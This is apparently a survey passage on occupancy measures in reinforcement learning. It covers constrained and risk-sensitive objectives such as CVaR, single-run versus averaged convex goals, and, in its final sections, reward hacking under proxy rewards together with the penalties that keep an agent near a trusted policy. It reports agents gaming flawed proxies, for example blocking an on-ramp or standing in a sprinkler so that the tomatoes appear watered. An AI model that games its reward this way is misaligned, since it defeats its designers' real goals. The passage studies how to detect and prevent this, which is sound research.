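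In their main experiment, Qin and colleagues simulated electric cars driving through a model of Manhattan with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. Each car chose its direction at every intersection and how long to charge at each station. It received a reward of 10 for reaching its goal and lost reward in proportion to the distance. The constraints limited the density of cars with little energy left and the density of cars at each station, so charging for longer made the first limit easier to meet and the second harder. Qin and colleagues compared their density method with three algorithms based on cost functions, averaging over ten trials. All four met the energy limit, but only the density method kept the stations below their limits, and it also earned the highest reward. Because the density is computed over all the steps of 2,000 runs, it can't be used to detect twenty cars arriving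 at a station at once.

The method also kept an electric motor from spending too much time at high temperatures. In a simulation of a drone spraying five regions of a farm, it came closest to the required amounts of pesticide. It does not guarantee that the agent respects the limits during training, and Qin and colleagues saw occasional violations in the early rounds.

### Nonlinear objectives with constraints

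Milosevic and Scherf argue that nonlinear objectives need not be harder for deep reinforcement learning than ordinary rewards. Actor-critic methods, which improve a policy in small steps using estimates of how good its actions are, can use the gradient of the objective at the current occupancy measure as their reward. For a small enough step, the nonlinear problem is then approximately an ordinary MDP. Q-learning is harder to adapt because it solves Bellman's optimality equation for a fixed reward, and the solution is not generally an optimal policy for the nonlinear objective.

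They reason that a neural network already makes the problem non-convex in the policy's parameters, so actor-critic methods are searching for a local optimum anyway. The shape of the objective can still matter. For the worker choosing between two jobs, a small step under the ordinary reward moves towards the better job, but under the variance penalty with κ = 3 it moves away. Milosevic and Scherf illustrate their own approach on a 5 by 5 grid, where two policies must be as different as possible while their mixture stays within 0.1 bits of an initial policy's behaviour. Their method bases its steps on distances between occupancy measures, and they report that it came close to the optimum. They consider scalable versions that reuse old data an open problem.

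Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, study agents that explore as widely as possible while respecting a convex constraint R(d) ≤ 0, such as a cost budget or a maximum divergence from an expert. They minimise

−H(d) + κ max(0, R(d))²

by changing the parameters of the policy. In each round the algorithm samples a batch of runs, estimates the occupancy measure, converts the gradient of this expression into a reward for each pair, and takes one policy-gradient step. It needs no multiplier to track the constraint.

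The theorem guarantees that the last policy is nearly optimal and nearly feasible on average, even though the objective is not concave in the policy's parameters. The proof uses the problem's hidden convexity. From any suboptimal measure, a short move in a straight line towards the optimal one improves the objective, and a small change in the parameters can produce that move if the map from parameters to measures has a well-behaved local inverse. Such an inverse exists in a finite MDP when every state has a positive starting probability and the policy has a bounded parameter for each state-action pair, with one action in each state as a reference.

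A squared penalty generally leaves a small violation, because the penalty is almost flat near the limit. If the driver maximised return with a squared penalty of weight κ on Ditch time above 18%, the overrun would be 1/(9κ), or about 0.011 with κ = 10. The weight must therefore grow like 1/ε to bring the violation below ε. The resulting bound on the number of runs grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 64. Wolf and colleagues expect that better estimation methods can reduce the bound.

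In experiments, they compared the method with a primal-dual algorithm that Ying and others published in 2025. The two tasks were a grid world with a safety limit and swinging up a pole on a moving cart while keeping the cart within a set range. The table shows how many of the policies saved late in training came within a given tolerance of the limit.

| Task and tolerance | Squared penalty | Primal-dual |
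|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid world, 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Cart and pole, 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Cart and pole, 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |

The primal-dual policies kept oscillating around the limit, as the driver's did. In the cart task, 86% of the policies trained with the squared penalty kept the pole up for more than 60 steps, against 42% for the primal-dual method. The theorem does not cover this task, because its states are continuous. Once κ was large enough, its value had little effect on the final result, but raising it from 0.005 to 100 in the grid world increased the training time from about 2,200 to 10,000 rounds.

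In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues limited the KL divergence from a reference policy that always steered a moving point towards the centre of an area. As they relaxed the limit, the agent covered the area more evenly.

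## Risk in a single run, which the occupancy measure averages away

A risk function F(d) assigns the same risk to all policies with the same occupancy measure, however much their individual runs differ. For example, two of the driver's policies from earlier carry different risks in a single run but share the table (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) for (slow, fast, climb). The committed driver decides before the run whether to always go fast (with probability 0.4) or always go slow, while the randomising driver goes fast with probability 11/41 on each visit to the Road.

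### One table, two risks

In an endless run, the committed driver enters the Ditch with probability 0.4, since a driver who always goes fast eventually enters it and one who always goes slow never does. The randomising driver enters it with probability 1. The chance of an accident within k moves is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^k) for the committed driver and 1 − (1 − 11/82)^k for the randomising driver, so the committed driver is more likely to have an accident over one or two moves.

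| Moves | Committed driver | Randomising driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| no limit | 0.40 | 1 |

The drivers also differ in how bad their bad runs are. Let X be the discounted share of a single run that the driver spends in the Ditch:

X = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t 1[s_t = Ditch]

The average of X over all runs is d(Ditch) = 0.18 for both drivers. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of X over the worst fraction α of runs. The committed driver's worst 40% of runs are those in which the driver always goes fast, so the CVaR at that level is 0.45. The randomising driver's CVaR is lower, about 0.29, because the other 60% of runs also include some time in the Ditch and the overall average is still 0.18.

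The chance of an accident and the CVaR can each take different values for the same d, so neither is a function of d. No choice of F, convex or not, can express them.

### What each kind of limit guarantees

A designer who wants to limit time in the Ditch can mean at least four things.

| Quantity to limit | Committed driver | Randomising driver |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of time in the Ditch | 0.18 | 0.18 |
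| Chance of ever entering the Ditch | 0.4 | 1 |
| CVaR for the worst 40% of runs | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Smallest limit that holds in every run | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The budgets of a constrained MDP limit the expected cost. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run includes any harm, which suits harms that happen once, such as wrecking the car. The committed driver is safer by that probability, but the randomising driver is safer by CVaR.

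In the last row, either driver can go fast at step 0, land in the Ditch and fail to climb out for arbitrarily many steps. The share of such a run spent in the Ditch can be arbitrarily close to 0.9, five times the budget. A positive budget on the average therefore does not usefully limit a single run, but it does limit how many runs can be bad. Since X is never negative, at most a share b/x of runs can have X ≥ x, and the CVaR at level α is at most b/α. With b = 0.18 and α = 0.4, this maximum is 0.45, which the committed driver reaches.

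A budget of zero does constrain individual runs if the cost is never negative. An expected total of zero then means that the total is zero in every run, apart from a set of runs with probability zero. For example, if d(s,a) = 0, the pair has probability zero at each of countably many steps, so the probability that it ever occurs in a run is also zero. If costs can be both positive and negative, a budget of zero gives no such guarantee, because negative costs can cancel positive ones. This applies to the earlier limit on the proportion of fast driving, which had costs of 0.9 and −0.1.

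A strict limit on every run can lower the return. Suppose the driver must keep X at or below 0.18 in all runs. Going fast at step t may lead to the Ditch at step t+1 and then to a very long stay there, with a total weight of up to 0.9^{t+1}. This weight first falls below 0.18 when t+1 = 17, so the driver must go slow through step 15 and may go fast from step 16 on. The return is about 1.019, compared with 1.04 under the average budget, and the expected Ditch time is only 0.083.

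### Discounting and late harm

That driver goes fast forever after step 16 and is certain to have an accident eventually. This is within the limit because discounting gives late accidents almost no weight. With γ = 0.9, a certain visit at step 100 adds only 0.1 × 0.9^100, or about 2.7 millionths, to the occupancy measure. Even if the car stays wrecked from then on, the wreck accounts for only about 27 millionths of all discounted time.

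These weights are appropriate if the process really stops with probability 0.1 after each step, since only 27 runs in a million then reach step 100, but they are misleading if γ is used only to keep sums finite or make learning easier. With γ = 0.99, the same visit would add about 0.0037, nearly 1,400 times as much.

Discounting can also weaken a ban in practice. Constraining a pair's occupancy to exactly zero forbids a visit at every step, but numerical solvers only satisfy constraints to within some tolerance. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of one millionth, a solution could visit a forbidden pair with probability one at step 110. Deleting the action from the model avoids this.

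### Enlarging the state

Since d does not record which visits belong to the same run, the usual remedy is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. For the chance of an accident, the earlier flag for a first visit to the Ditch is enough. It splits the Road into two states, one for before the first accident and one for after. In this larger MDP, the two drivers no longer have the same occupancy measure.

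| Driver | Slow, no accident yet | Fast, no accident yet | Slow, after accident | Fast, after accident | In the Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Randomising | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Adding the two slow columns together, and the two fast columns together, gives the original table. The last three columns sum to the share of discounted time after the first accident begins, which is 0.33 for the committed driver and 0.55 for the randomising driver. If the process stops with probability 0.1 after each step, these are the chances of an accident before it stops. A limit on this chance is linear in the larger measure, so the linear program can include it as an ordinary budget constraint.

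For an endless run without discounting, we can count the fast steps before the first accident. The committed driver takes 0.8 on average and the randomising driver takes 2. Each fast step leads to the Ditch with probability 0.5, so their chances of an accident are 0.4 and 1, as before.

Other kinds of risk require adding different information to the state. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) concerns the worst single step of a run, and adds the highest cost so far to the state. When each step's cost is either 0 or 1, this is the same as the flag. To keep the total cost of every run within a limit, one can instead add the remaining allowance to the state, as *Saute RL* (2022) does for limits that must hold with probability 1.

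### CVaR as a series of linear programs

The CVaR of a run's total cost takes more work, because which runs count as the worst depends on the policy. A formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev avoids having to identify them:

CVaR_α(X) = min_z { z + E[max(0, X − z)] / α }

For a given threshold z, the formula divides the average excess over z by α and adds the result to z. The best z separates the worst share α of runs from the rest. For either driver, z = 0 gives 0.18/0.4 = 0.45. No other threshold gives a lower value for the committed driver, but a threshold of about 0.19 gives 0.29 for the randomising driver. For returns, where low values are bad, *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) uses the mirror image of the formula, with a maximum over z and the average shortfall below z.

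The excess max(0, X − z) depends on the total for a whole run, so it is not a weighted sum of the entries of d. If the state includes the cost so far, the excess becomes a single cost at the end of the run, and its average is linear in the occupancy measure over the larger state space. In a discounted process that never ends, one can instead update the threshold after each step by subtracting the new cost and dividing by γ, because all later costs count for less. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) attributes this method to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). A driver with a threshold of 0.19 has a new threshold of 0.19/0.9 = 0.21 after a step on the Road, or (0.19 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.10 after a step in the Ditch.

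With z fixed, minimising the average excess is an ordinary MDP on the larger state space, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that some deterministic policy on this larger space attains the best CVaR. Choosing randomly between two policies can give a much higher CVaR than the weighted average of their CVaRs. At the 40% level, the CVaR is 0 for always going slow and about 0.55 for always going fast. The average of these with weights 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.22, but the committed driver, who mixes the two policies in those proportions, has a CVaR of 0.45.

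This also makes CVaR concave in the larger measure rather than convex, because it is the minimum of many linear functions, one for each z. Minimising it over z and the measure together is not a linear program, but minimising over the measure for a fixed z is. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (Carpin, Chow and Pavone, 2016) therefore solves a separate linear program for each of a range of thresholds and keeps the best solution. The paper credits Haskell and Jain with an earlier occupancy-based method for discounted costs, and extends it to undiscounted costs in processes that eventually end.

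Their version adds two numbers to the state, the accumulated cost (rounded to a grid) and the number of steps so far. The process stops after a fixed number of steps, and they bound the error from both the rounding and the early stop. Adding 200 cost levels and 50 steps to a model with 100 states and four actions increases the number of unknowns from 400 to four million. When the costs are whole numbers, one can drop the step counter. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) uses only one unknown for each combination of state, action and accumulated cost.

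Carpin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 15 time units. Faster moves were more likely to fail, and a failed move used up time without progress. In 1,000 runs, the policy with the lowest expected time took 15 units or more 61 times. The policy with the lowest CVaR for the worst 5% of runs did so fewer than 30 times, but it was slower on average. A designer can also use the larger occupancy measure to find the probability of every possible total time and decide whether the deadline is realistic.

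Larger problems are often difficult because the agent receives no signal until late in the run. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* reports that practitioners often resort to capping rewards or introducing risk gradually during training.

### Risk per step instead of risk per run

One can avoid the larger state by measuring a different risk. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend earlier work by Bonetti and others that applies a risk measure to the reward of a single step, drawn at random from d. An optimized certainty equivalent of a random reward Z is

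max_z { z + E[g(Z − z)] }

where the function g describes the designer's attitude to outcomes above and below z. With g(u) = u it is the ordinary average, and with g(u) = −max(0, −u)/α it is the CVaR for the worst share α of steps.

With z fixed, this is an ordinary MDP with the reward z + g(r(s,a) − z), and constraints of the same form become ordinary cost constraints. Lee and colleagues can therefore use any standard learning algorithm to improve the policy, while an outer loop adjusts the thresholds and the multipliers λ. They prove that replacing the constraints with penalties weighted by λ leaves the optimal value unchanged, provided that some policy strictly satisfies the constraints for every threshold in a region around the best one. Their convergence theorem guarantees only that the algorithm reaches a point where small changes in the thresholds bring little improvement.

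The method addresses a different problem from the one in the two-driver example. Its risk depends only on d, so both drivers get the same value. For each driver, the worst 40% of steps consists of the 18% that earn 0 and another 22% that earn 1, for an average of 0.55. Lee and colleagues write that two policies with the same occupancy measure must be identical, but this holds only for stationary policies, and only in the states they visit.

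For costs of 0 or 1, the per-step CVaR is the expected cost divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. For example, limiting it to 0.5 for the worst 10% of steps (α = 0.1) is the same as an ordinary budget of 0.05. The per-step measure is more useful for costs that vary in size, such as speed, because it depends on how extreme the worst values are. It can also counteract discounting, because as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst reward the policy can receive at any step, however late. But at α = 0.05, a visit with a weight of 2.7 millionths still has almost no effect.

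Lee and colleagues trained a simple simulated robot on four navigation tasks. A standard algorithm without constraints had average costs between 38 and 207 per episode, while their algorithm had none in the last ten evaluation episodes. The reward fell in three tasks, most sharply from 24.3 to 2.6 in a task with buttons, and rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in a task that involved pushing an object. Ten episodes without costs are weak evidence about rare failures, since even a robot that fails in a quarter of all episodes has about a 6% chance of completing ten without failing. In tasks with a speed limit, the learned threshold settled close to the matching quantile of the robot's speeds, as the theory predicts.

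### One run and the average of many

The same gap between runs and averages affects the convex objectives of the previous section, such as exploring widely or imitating a demonstrator. Let d̂ be the table of shares in a single run, so that d is the average of d̂ over runs. If F is convex, Jensen's inequality says that

F(E[d̂]) ≤ E[F(d̂)]

The left side, F(d), is the risk of the average run, and the right side is the average risk over runs. Suppose damage is X², the square of the time in the Ditch. Then F(d) = 0.18² = 0.032 for both drivers, but the average of X² is 0.085 for the committed driver and 0.045 for the randomising driver. With this choice of damage, the difference between the two sides is the variance of X.

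An exploring agent that picks one of ten corridors at random and stays there covers all ten equally on average, so its occupancy measure looks ideal, but in any one run it sees only one corridor. Similarly, a log barrier that keeps the expected Ditch time below 0.18 is finite for many policies that exceed 0.18 in some runs. If the barrier were computed for each run and then averaged, it would be infinite for all of those policies.

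Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers had overlooked this gap. Most work on convex objectives optimises F(d), as if the agent had infinitely many runs, while a trading strategy or a medical treatment may have only one. Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from choosing a policy by F(d) when its actual performance is the average of F over batches of n runs. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss is at most

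4LT √(2|S| log(4T/δ) / n)

where T is the number of steps in a run and L limits how fast F can change. The bound shows that the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but it is loose. With two states, ten steps, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 207 for a single run, although values of F can then differ by at most 2. It falls below 2 only after about 10,700 runs. Nor does it cover entropy or KL divergence without some adjustment, because their slopes are unbounded near zero.

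So the evidence that the loss can be real comes from examples. Mutti and colleagues built three small MDPs and compared the best policy for a single run with the best policy for F(d), over 1,000 runs each.

| Aim | Steps per run | Best single-run policy | Best policy for F(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread time evenly over three states | 6 | even in every run | uneven in some runs |
| High CVaR of return, worst 40% | 5 | adapts to gains and losses so far | cannot adapt, and performs clearly worse |
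| Match an expert's shares of 1/3 and 2/3 | 12 | exact match in every run | mismatch in some runs |

The example MDPs are deliberately very simple, so the results show that the gap can be large but not how large it usually is. The CVaR example also fits the framework less neatly than the others, because for a fixed table d the return is a single number and has no worst 40%. CVaR becomes an average of some function of d̂ only once the threshold z is fixed. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes a related limit. The single-run framework includes expected utility, where the agent values each run's return by a nonlinear function, but apparently not prospect theory, which also distorts the probabilities.

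Linear objectives escape the problem entirely. The expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, so

E[ Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) d̂(s,a) ] = Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) d(s,a)

and the best policy is the same for one run as for a million. Mutti and colleagues show that linear budgets on expected cost escape too. A linear limit on the cost of each run does not, as the driver who has to wait until step 16 illustrates.

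### Memory and computation

If the objective is a function of d, a stationary policy is enough, because some stationary policy produces each occupancy measure. An objective that depends on individual runs may require the agent to remember what it has done. Suppose an agent can choose between two states at each of 12 steps and wants to spend exactly a third of the run in the first. If it picks the first state with probability 1/3 at every step, it succeeds in only 24% of runs, while an agent that counts its visits can succeed in every run.

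*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves the corresponding result for infinite-horizon discounted MDPs. In some MDPs with convex objectives, policies that depend on the time step do strictly better than stationary ones, and policies that depend on the whole history do better still.

The fix is again to enlarge the state. Mutti and colleagues replace it with the full history and give a reward of F(d̂) at the end, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP with more than |S|^T states. With ten states and 20 steps, that is already more than 10^20. If F depends only on undiscounted counts, the order of the visits does not matter, so the agent does not need the full history. With three states and six steps, there are 729 sequences of states but only 28 tables of counts. Discounting removes most of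 this reduction. Santos and colleagues store a running table of discounted visits, and with γ = 0.9 every history produces a different table.

Santos and colleagues show that even deciding whether some policy brings the single-run risk below a given level is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm works in every case. Their proof uses the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. Each number becomes a state in which the agent includes or excludes it, and F is the squared distance between the sum of the included numbers and the target.

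Suppose an agent chooses among the numbers 3, 5 and 8, aiming for a sum of 7. If it includes each number with probability 7/16, its sum averages 7, so its F(d) is zero and the averaged problem is easy. But no single run can reach 7. The closest possible sum is 8, from either 8 alone or 3 and 5 together, which gives a squared error of 1. The randomising agent's squared error averages about 24. Nobody knows a fast method for finding the best selection from a long list of large numbers.

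Learning adds less difficulty than planning. Mutti and colleagues show that regret over K episodes grows only as √K if F has a suitable linear representation and the agent has a planner that solves the enlarged problem. They call these assumptions fairly strong. The longer *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) examines the role of memory and how hard computation and learning are for various numbers of runs.

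The 2022 paper also suggested that the difference between one run and many fades over an infinite horizon. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) disputes this. With discounting, the randomness in an infinite run does not average out, because the early steps carry most of the weight (65% for the first ten when γ = 0.9). Without discounting, the suggestion holds for the randomising driver, whose share of time in the Ditch approaches the same value in every run, but not for the committed driver, whose long-run share is 0 in some runs and 0.5 in others.

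Approximate planning can still recover some of the loss. Santos and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses each action by simulating possible continuations from the current state, so the agent plans only for the run it is in. They tested it with γ = 0.9 on nine combinations of task and environment, ten times each. It beat the best policy for F(d) in eight and tied in the ninth, which was imitation in a taxi simulation. On a frozen-lake grid, it reduced the imitation error from 0.05 to 0.02. The method needs a simulator of the environment, and its running table, which has an entry for every state-action pair, may be impractical in large problems.

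## Holding an agent near a trusted policy when its reward may be wrong

Budgets and risk functions are useful when the reward function is otherwise right, but often it isn't. Designers usually train an agent on a proxy reward r̃, written by hand or learned from human judgements, that only roughly matches the true reward r. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Karwowski and colleagues use occupancy measures to explain how this happens in an MDP. The proxy and true returns are both linear in d, so each reward function corresponds to a direction across the occupancy polytope, and a path that increases the proxy return may decrease the true return.

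### Where the path turns

Only part of a reward function affects how it ranks policies. Adding the same amount to every reward, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged. Projecting the reward function onto the directions in which d can move removes the parts that don't affect the ranking and leaves the direction in which the return rises fastest. The angle θ between the projections of r and r̃ measures how much the two rewards disagree, and it is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

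Suppose training starts at a point inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If θ is below 90°, the true return also rises at first. At the boundary, the path must follow a face of the polytope in the direction that still raises the proxy return fastest. This direction may be more than 90° from the true reward, in which case the true return falls while the proxy return keeps rising.

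The driver's original polytope is a line segment, so a path inside it cannot turn. Adding the tow truck makes the polytope a triangle. Suppose the proxy is the usual reward of 1 for slow, 2 for fast and 0 in the Ditch, but the true reward is −3 for climbing and −2 for calling the truck. The angle between the two rewards is about 41°. The driver starts by choosing at random between the two actions available in each state.

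| Point on the path | d for (slow, fast, climb, tow) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.39, 0.39, 0.11, 0.11) | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| Boundary | (0.34, 0.45, 0, 0.20) | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| End | (0, 0.69, 0, 0.31) | 1.38 | 0.76 |

On the way to the boundary, the driver switches from climbing to using the truck, which raises both the proxy return and the true return. After that, the driver can raise the proxy return only by replacing slow driving with fast driving, which lowers the true return.

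The path always takes the steepest direction available, so each turn reduces the proxy gain per unit of distance. Later stretches therefore point further away from the proxy, which makes a loss of true reward more likely the longer the optimisation continues. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path.

To measure how common such losses are, they generated grids, trees and random MDPs with up to 512 states and discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. For each process they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in varying proportions to get ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This count includes drops of any size, and the percentage depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it does not estimate how often proxies fail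 in practice. But the effect does occur without a specially constructed example.

### Stopping before the loss

If a designer knows an upper bound θ on the angle between the rewards, training can stop before the true return falls. Karwowski and colleagues prove that it should stop at the first step from d to d′ for which

[J̃(d′) − J̃(d)] / ‖d′ − d‖ < sin θ × ‖r̃‖

where J̃ is the proxy return, ‖r̃‖ is the length of the projected proxy, and ‖d′ − d‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. A step at an angle φ to the proxy gains cos φ × ‖r̃‖ per unit of distance. Some reward within θ of the proxy is at an angle of φ + θ to the step, and it falls if this exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ.

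For the driver with a tow truck, ‖r̃‖ is 0.525 and the threshold for 41° is 0.344. The gain per unit of distance is 0.525 on the first stretch and 0.303 on the second, so the rule stops training at the boundary, where the true return is 0.84. If the designer had wrongly assumed an angle below about 35°, the threshold would have been under 0.303 and training would have continued to the end.

In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment. This happens because the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle would fall, even if most others would still rise. If the driver's proxy were correct, stopping at the boundary would give a return of 1.25 instead of 1.38. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. The method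 also requires estimates of the occupancy measures and of θ, for which they suggest spot checks with an expensive but reliable evaluation, such as expert judgement.

### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

In the tow-truck example, the true return drops from 0.84 to 0.76 but still ends above its starting value of 0.60. Whether this is a failure depends on the standard of comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues compare with a base policy, which is a trusted policy such as typical human driving, and define reward hacking in two steps:

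1. A proxy is a reward function that has a positive correlation q with the true reward, over state-action pairs drawn from the base policy's occupancy measure d_0.
2. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes reward functions such as −r, which nobody would choose as a proxy. The base policy is a natural threshold, since a designer whose optimised policy does worse would have been better off keeping the base policy. By this definition, the driver with the tow truck is not reward hacking if the base policy is the starting policy.

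Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy and true rewards are highly correlated. In the original driver example, without the truck, suppose the base policy has the table (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) for (slow, fast, climb). Suppose also that the true reward for climbing is −1, but the proxy gives it 0. The correlation between the two rewards under the base policy is 0.97. But optimising the proxy leads to always going fast, which raises the proxy return from 1.04 to 1.10 and lowers the true return from 0.86 to 0.65.

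The definition also covers learned rewards. If the mean squared error of a learned reward under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, the correlation between the two rewards is at least 1 − ε. The two may still differ by any amount on state-action pairs that the base policy never visits.

### A lower bound on the true improvement

Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over pairs drawn from d_0, and let J_0 and J̃_0 be the base policy's true and proxy returns. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

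(J − J_0)/σ ≥ (1/q) × [ (J̃ − J̃_0)/σ̃ − √((1−q²) χ²) ]

where the χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure d is from d_0:

χ² = Σ_{s,a} (d(s,a) − d_0(s,a))² / d_0(s,a)

The left side is the true improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The right side subtracts an allowance for the proxy's errors from the proxy improvement, measured in standard deviations of the proxy. The allowance grows with the distance from the base policy and with 1 − q², the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not explain.

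To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under d_0, and call them z and z̃. The difference z̃ − qz then has mean 0 and variance 1 − q². Moving from d_0 to d changes its average by Σ(d − d_0)(z̃ − qz), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this change to √((1−q²)χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

For the driver who always goes fast, χ² is 1.5. The proxy improvement is 0.095 standard deviations and the allowance is 0.312, so the bound is −0.224. The true change is −0.219, so the bound is nearly exact.

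A weaker proxy lowers the bound's maximum value, because it shrinks the bracket by a larger factor than it raises 1/q. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound is at most √χ² times (1−√(1−q²))/q. This multiplier of √χ² is 0.78 for a correlation of 0.97 and 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3.

The theorem requires d(s,a) to be zero wherever d_0(s,a) is zero. If the base policy never drives fast, the correlation contains no information about fast driving, and χ² is infinite for any policy that does drive fast. The method therefore cannot certify an improvement that depends on an action the base policy never takes.

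Any policy with a positive bound is guaranteed to be better than the base policy, but there may be no such policy. For every q between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an MDP in which some policy improves both returns but the bound is never positive. They also construct one in which maximising the bound gives the truly best policy. In the driver's case, the bound reaches its maximum, zero, at the base policy. The truly best policy is always to go slow, but optimising the proxy moves the policy in the opposite direction, and no penalty on distance could reveal that. Laidlaw and colleagues add that one can test empirically whether the bound is positive. But this requires an estimate of q, which depends on the unknown true reward.

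### How ORPO applies the penalty

Dropping the constants from the bound leaves the objective

maximise J̃ − κ√χ², with κ = σ̃√(1−q²)

This is caution in the earlier sense, with √χ² as the risk function. Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm for it occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). Each round has four steps:

1. Collect runs from the current policy and from the base policy.
2. Estimate the ratio d/d_0 with a classifier trained on these runs.
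3. Estimate χ² as the average of d/d_0 − 1 over the current policy's pairs.
4. Replace each reward r̃(s,a) with r̃(s,a) − (κ/√χ²) × d(s,a)/d_0(s,a), and improve the policy for this new reward with a standard algorithm.

For the driver, the theory gives κ = 0.16. If the current policy is always to go fast, the ratio is 2.5 for both fast driving and climbing, so each of these steps loses about 0.33. The return from always going fast falls from 1.10 to 0.77, and the next update moves the policy back towards slow driving.

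Because of the square root, the objective is linear along any straight line from d_0, since both the proxy gain and √χ² grow in proportion to the distance. The best point on the line is therefore either the base policy or a point on the boundary of the polytope. The driver should stay at the base policy if κ is above about 0.049 and always go fast if κ is below it. In general, as κ falls from a large value, the first policy to score higher than the base policy is the one with the highest ratio of proxy gain to √χ².

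One could also penalise the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. KL averages the logarithm of d/d_0, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself. If the new policy visits a state-action pair a thousand times as often as the base policy does, that pair adds about 7 per unit of occupancy to the KL divergence and 1,000 to χ². The χ² penalty therefore deters behaviour that is rare under the base policy more strongly, but its estimate depends heavily on the largest ratios, which classifiers estimate least reliably.

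### Why similar actions are not enough

Developers currently keep an agent near a trusted policy by penalising differences in actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model on a reward function learned from people's judgements of its replies, and usually subtract a KL penalty for changes in the probabilities of those replies. Over many steps, a small change in action probabilities can greatly change how much time the agent spends in each state.

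Suppose an agent starts in a good state and may slip into a bad one it can never leave. With γ = 0.99, increasing the chance of slipping from 0.001 to 0.01 per step raises the bad state's occupancy from about 0.09 to 0.50.

| Divergence from the old policy | Between actions, averaged over time | Between occupancy measures |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.007 | 0.56 |
| χ² | 0.04 | 2.05 |

The action divergence is small because the agent in the good state still chooses to stay there with 99% probability, and the policies are identical in the bad state. The longer the agent spends in the bad state, the less the choice that led there contributes to the average.

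Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version of this example. For any correlation, and any way of measuring and scaling the action divergence, there is an MDP in which some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward. Their construction doubles a small exit probability and sets γ close enough to 1 to make the penalty negligible. Because γ depends on the penalty, the theorem does not rule out that a penalty that grows with the time horizon could work. Dividing the average action KL by 1−γ gives an upper bound on the occupancy KL, which is 0.71 in the example above. But such a strong penalty also discourages harmless changes.

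### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments with known flaws in the proxy.

- In a traffic simulation with a few autonomous cars, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commuting time. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramp so that traffic on the highway could move freely.
- In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of restrictions, and the proxy omits their political cost.
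- In a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of the insulin.
- In RLHF, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one serves as the true reward.
- In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

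The table gives the median true return over five training runs with different random seeds. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
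| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
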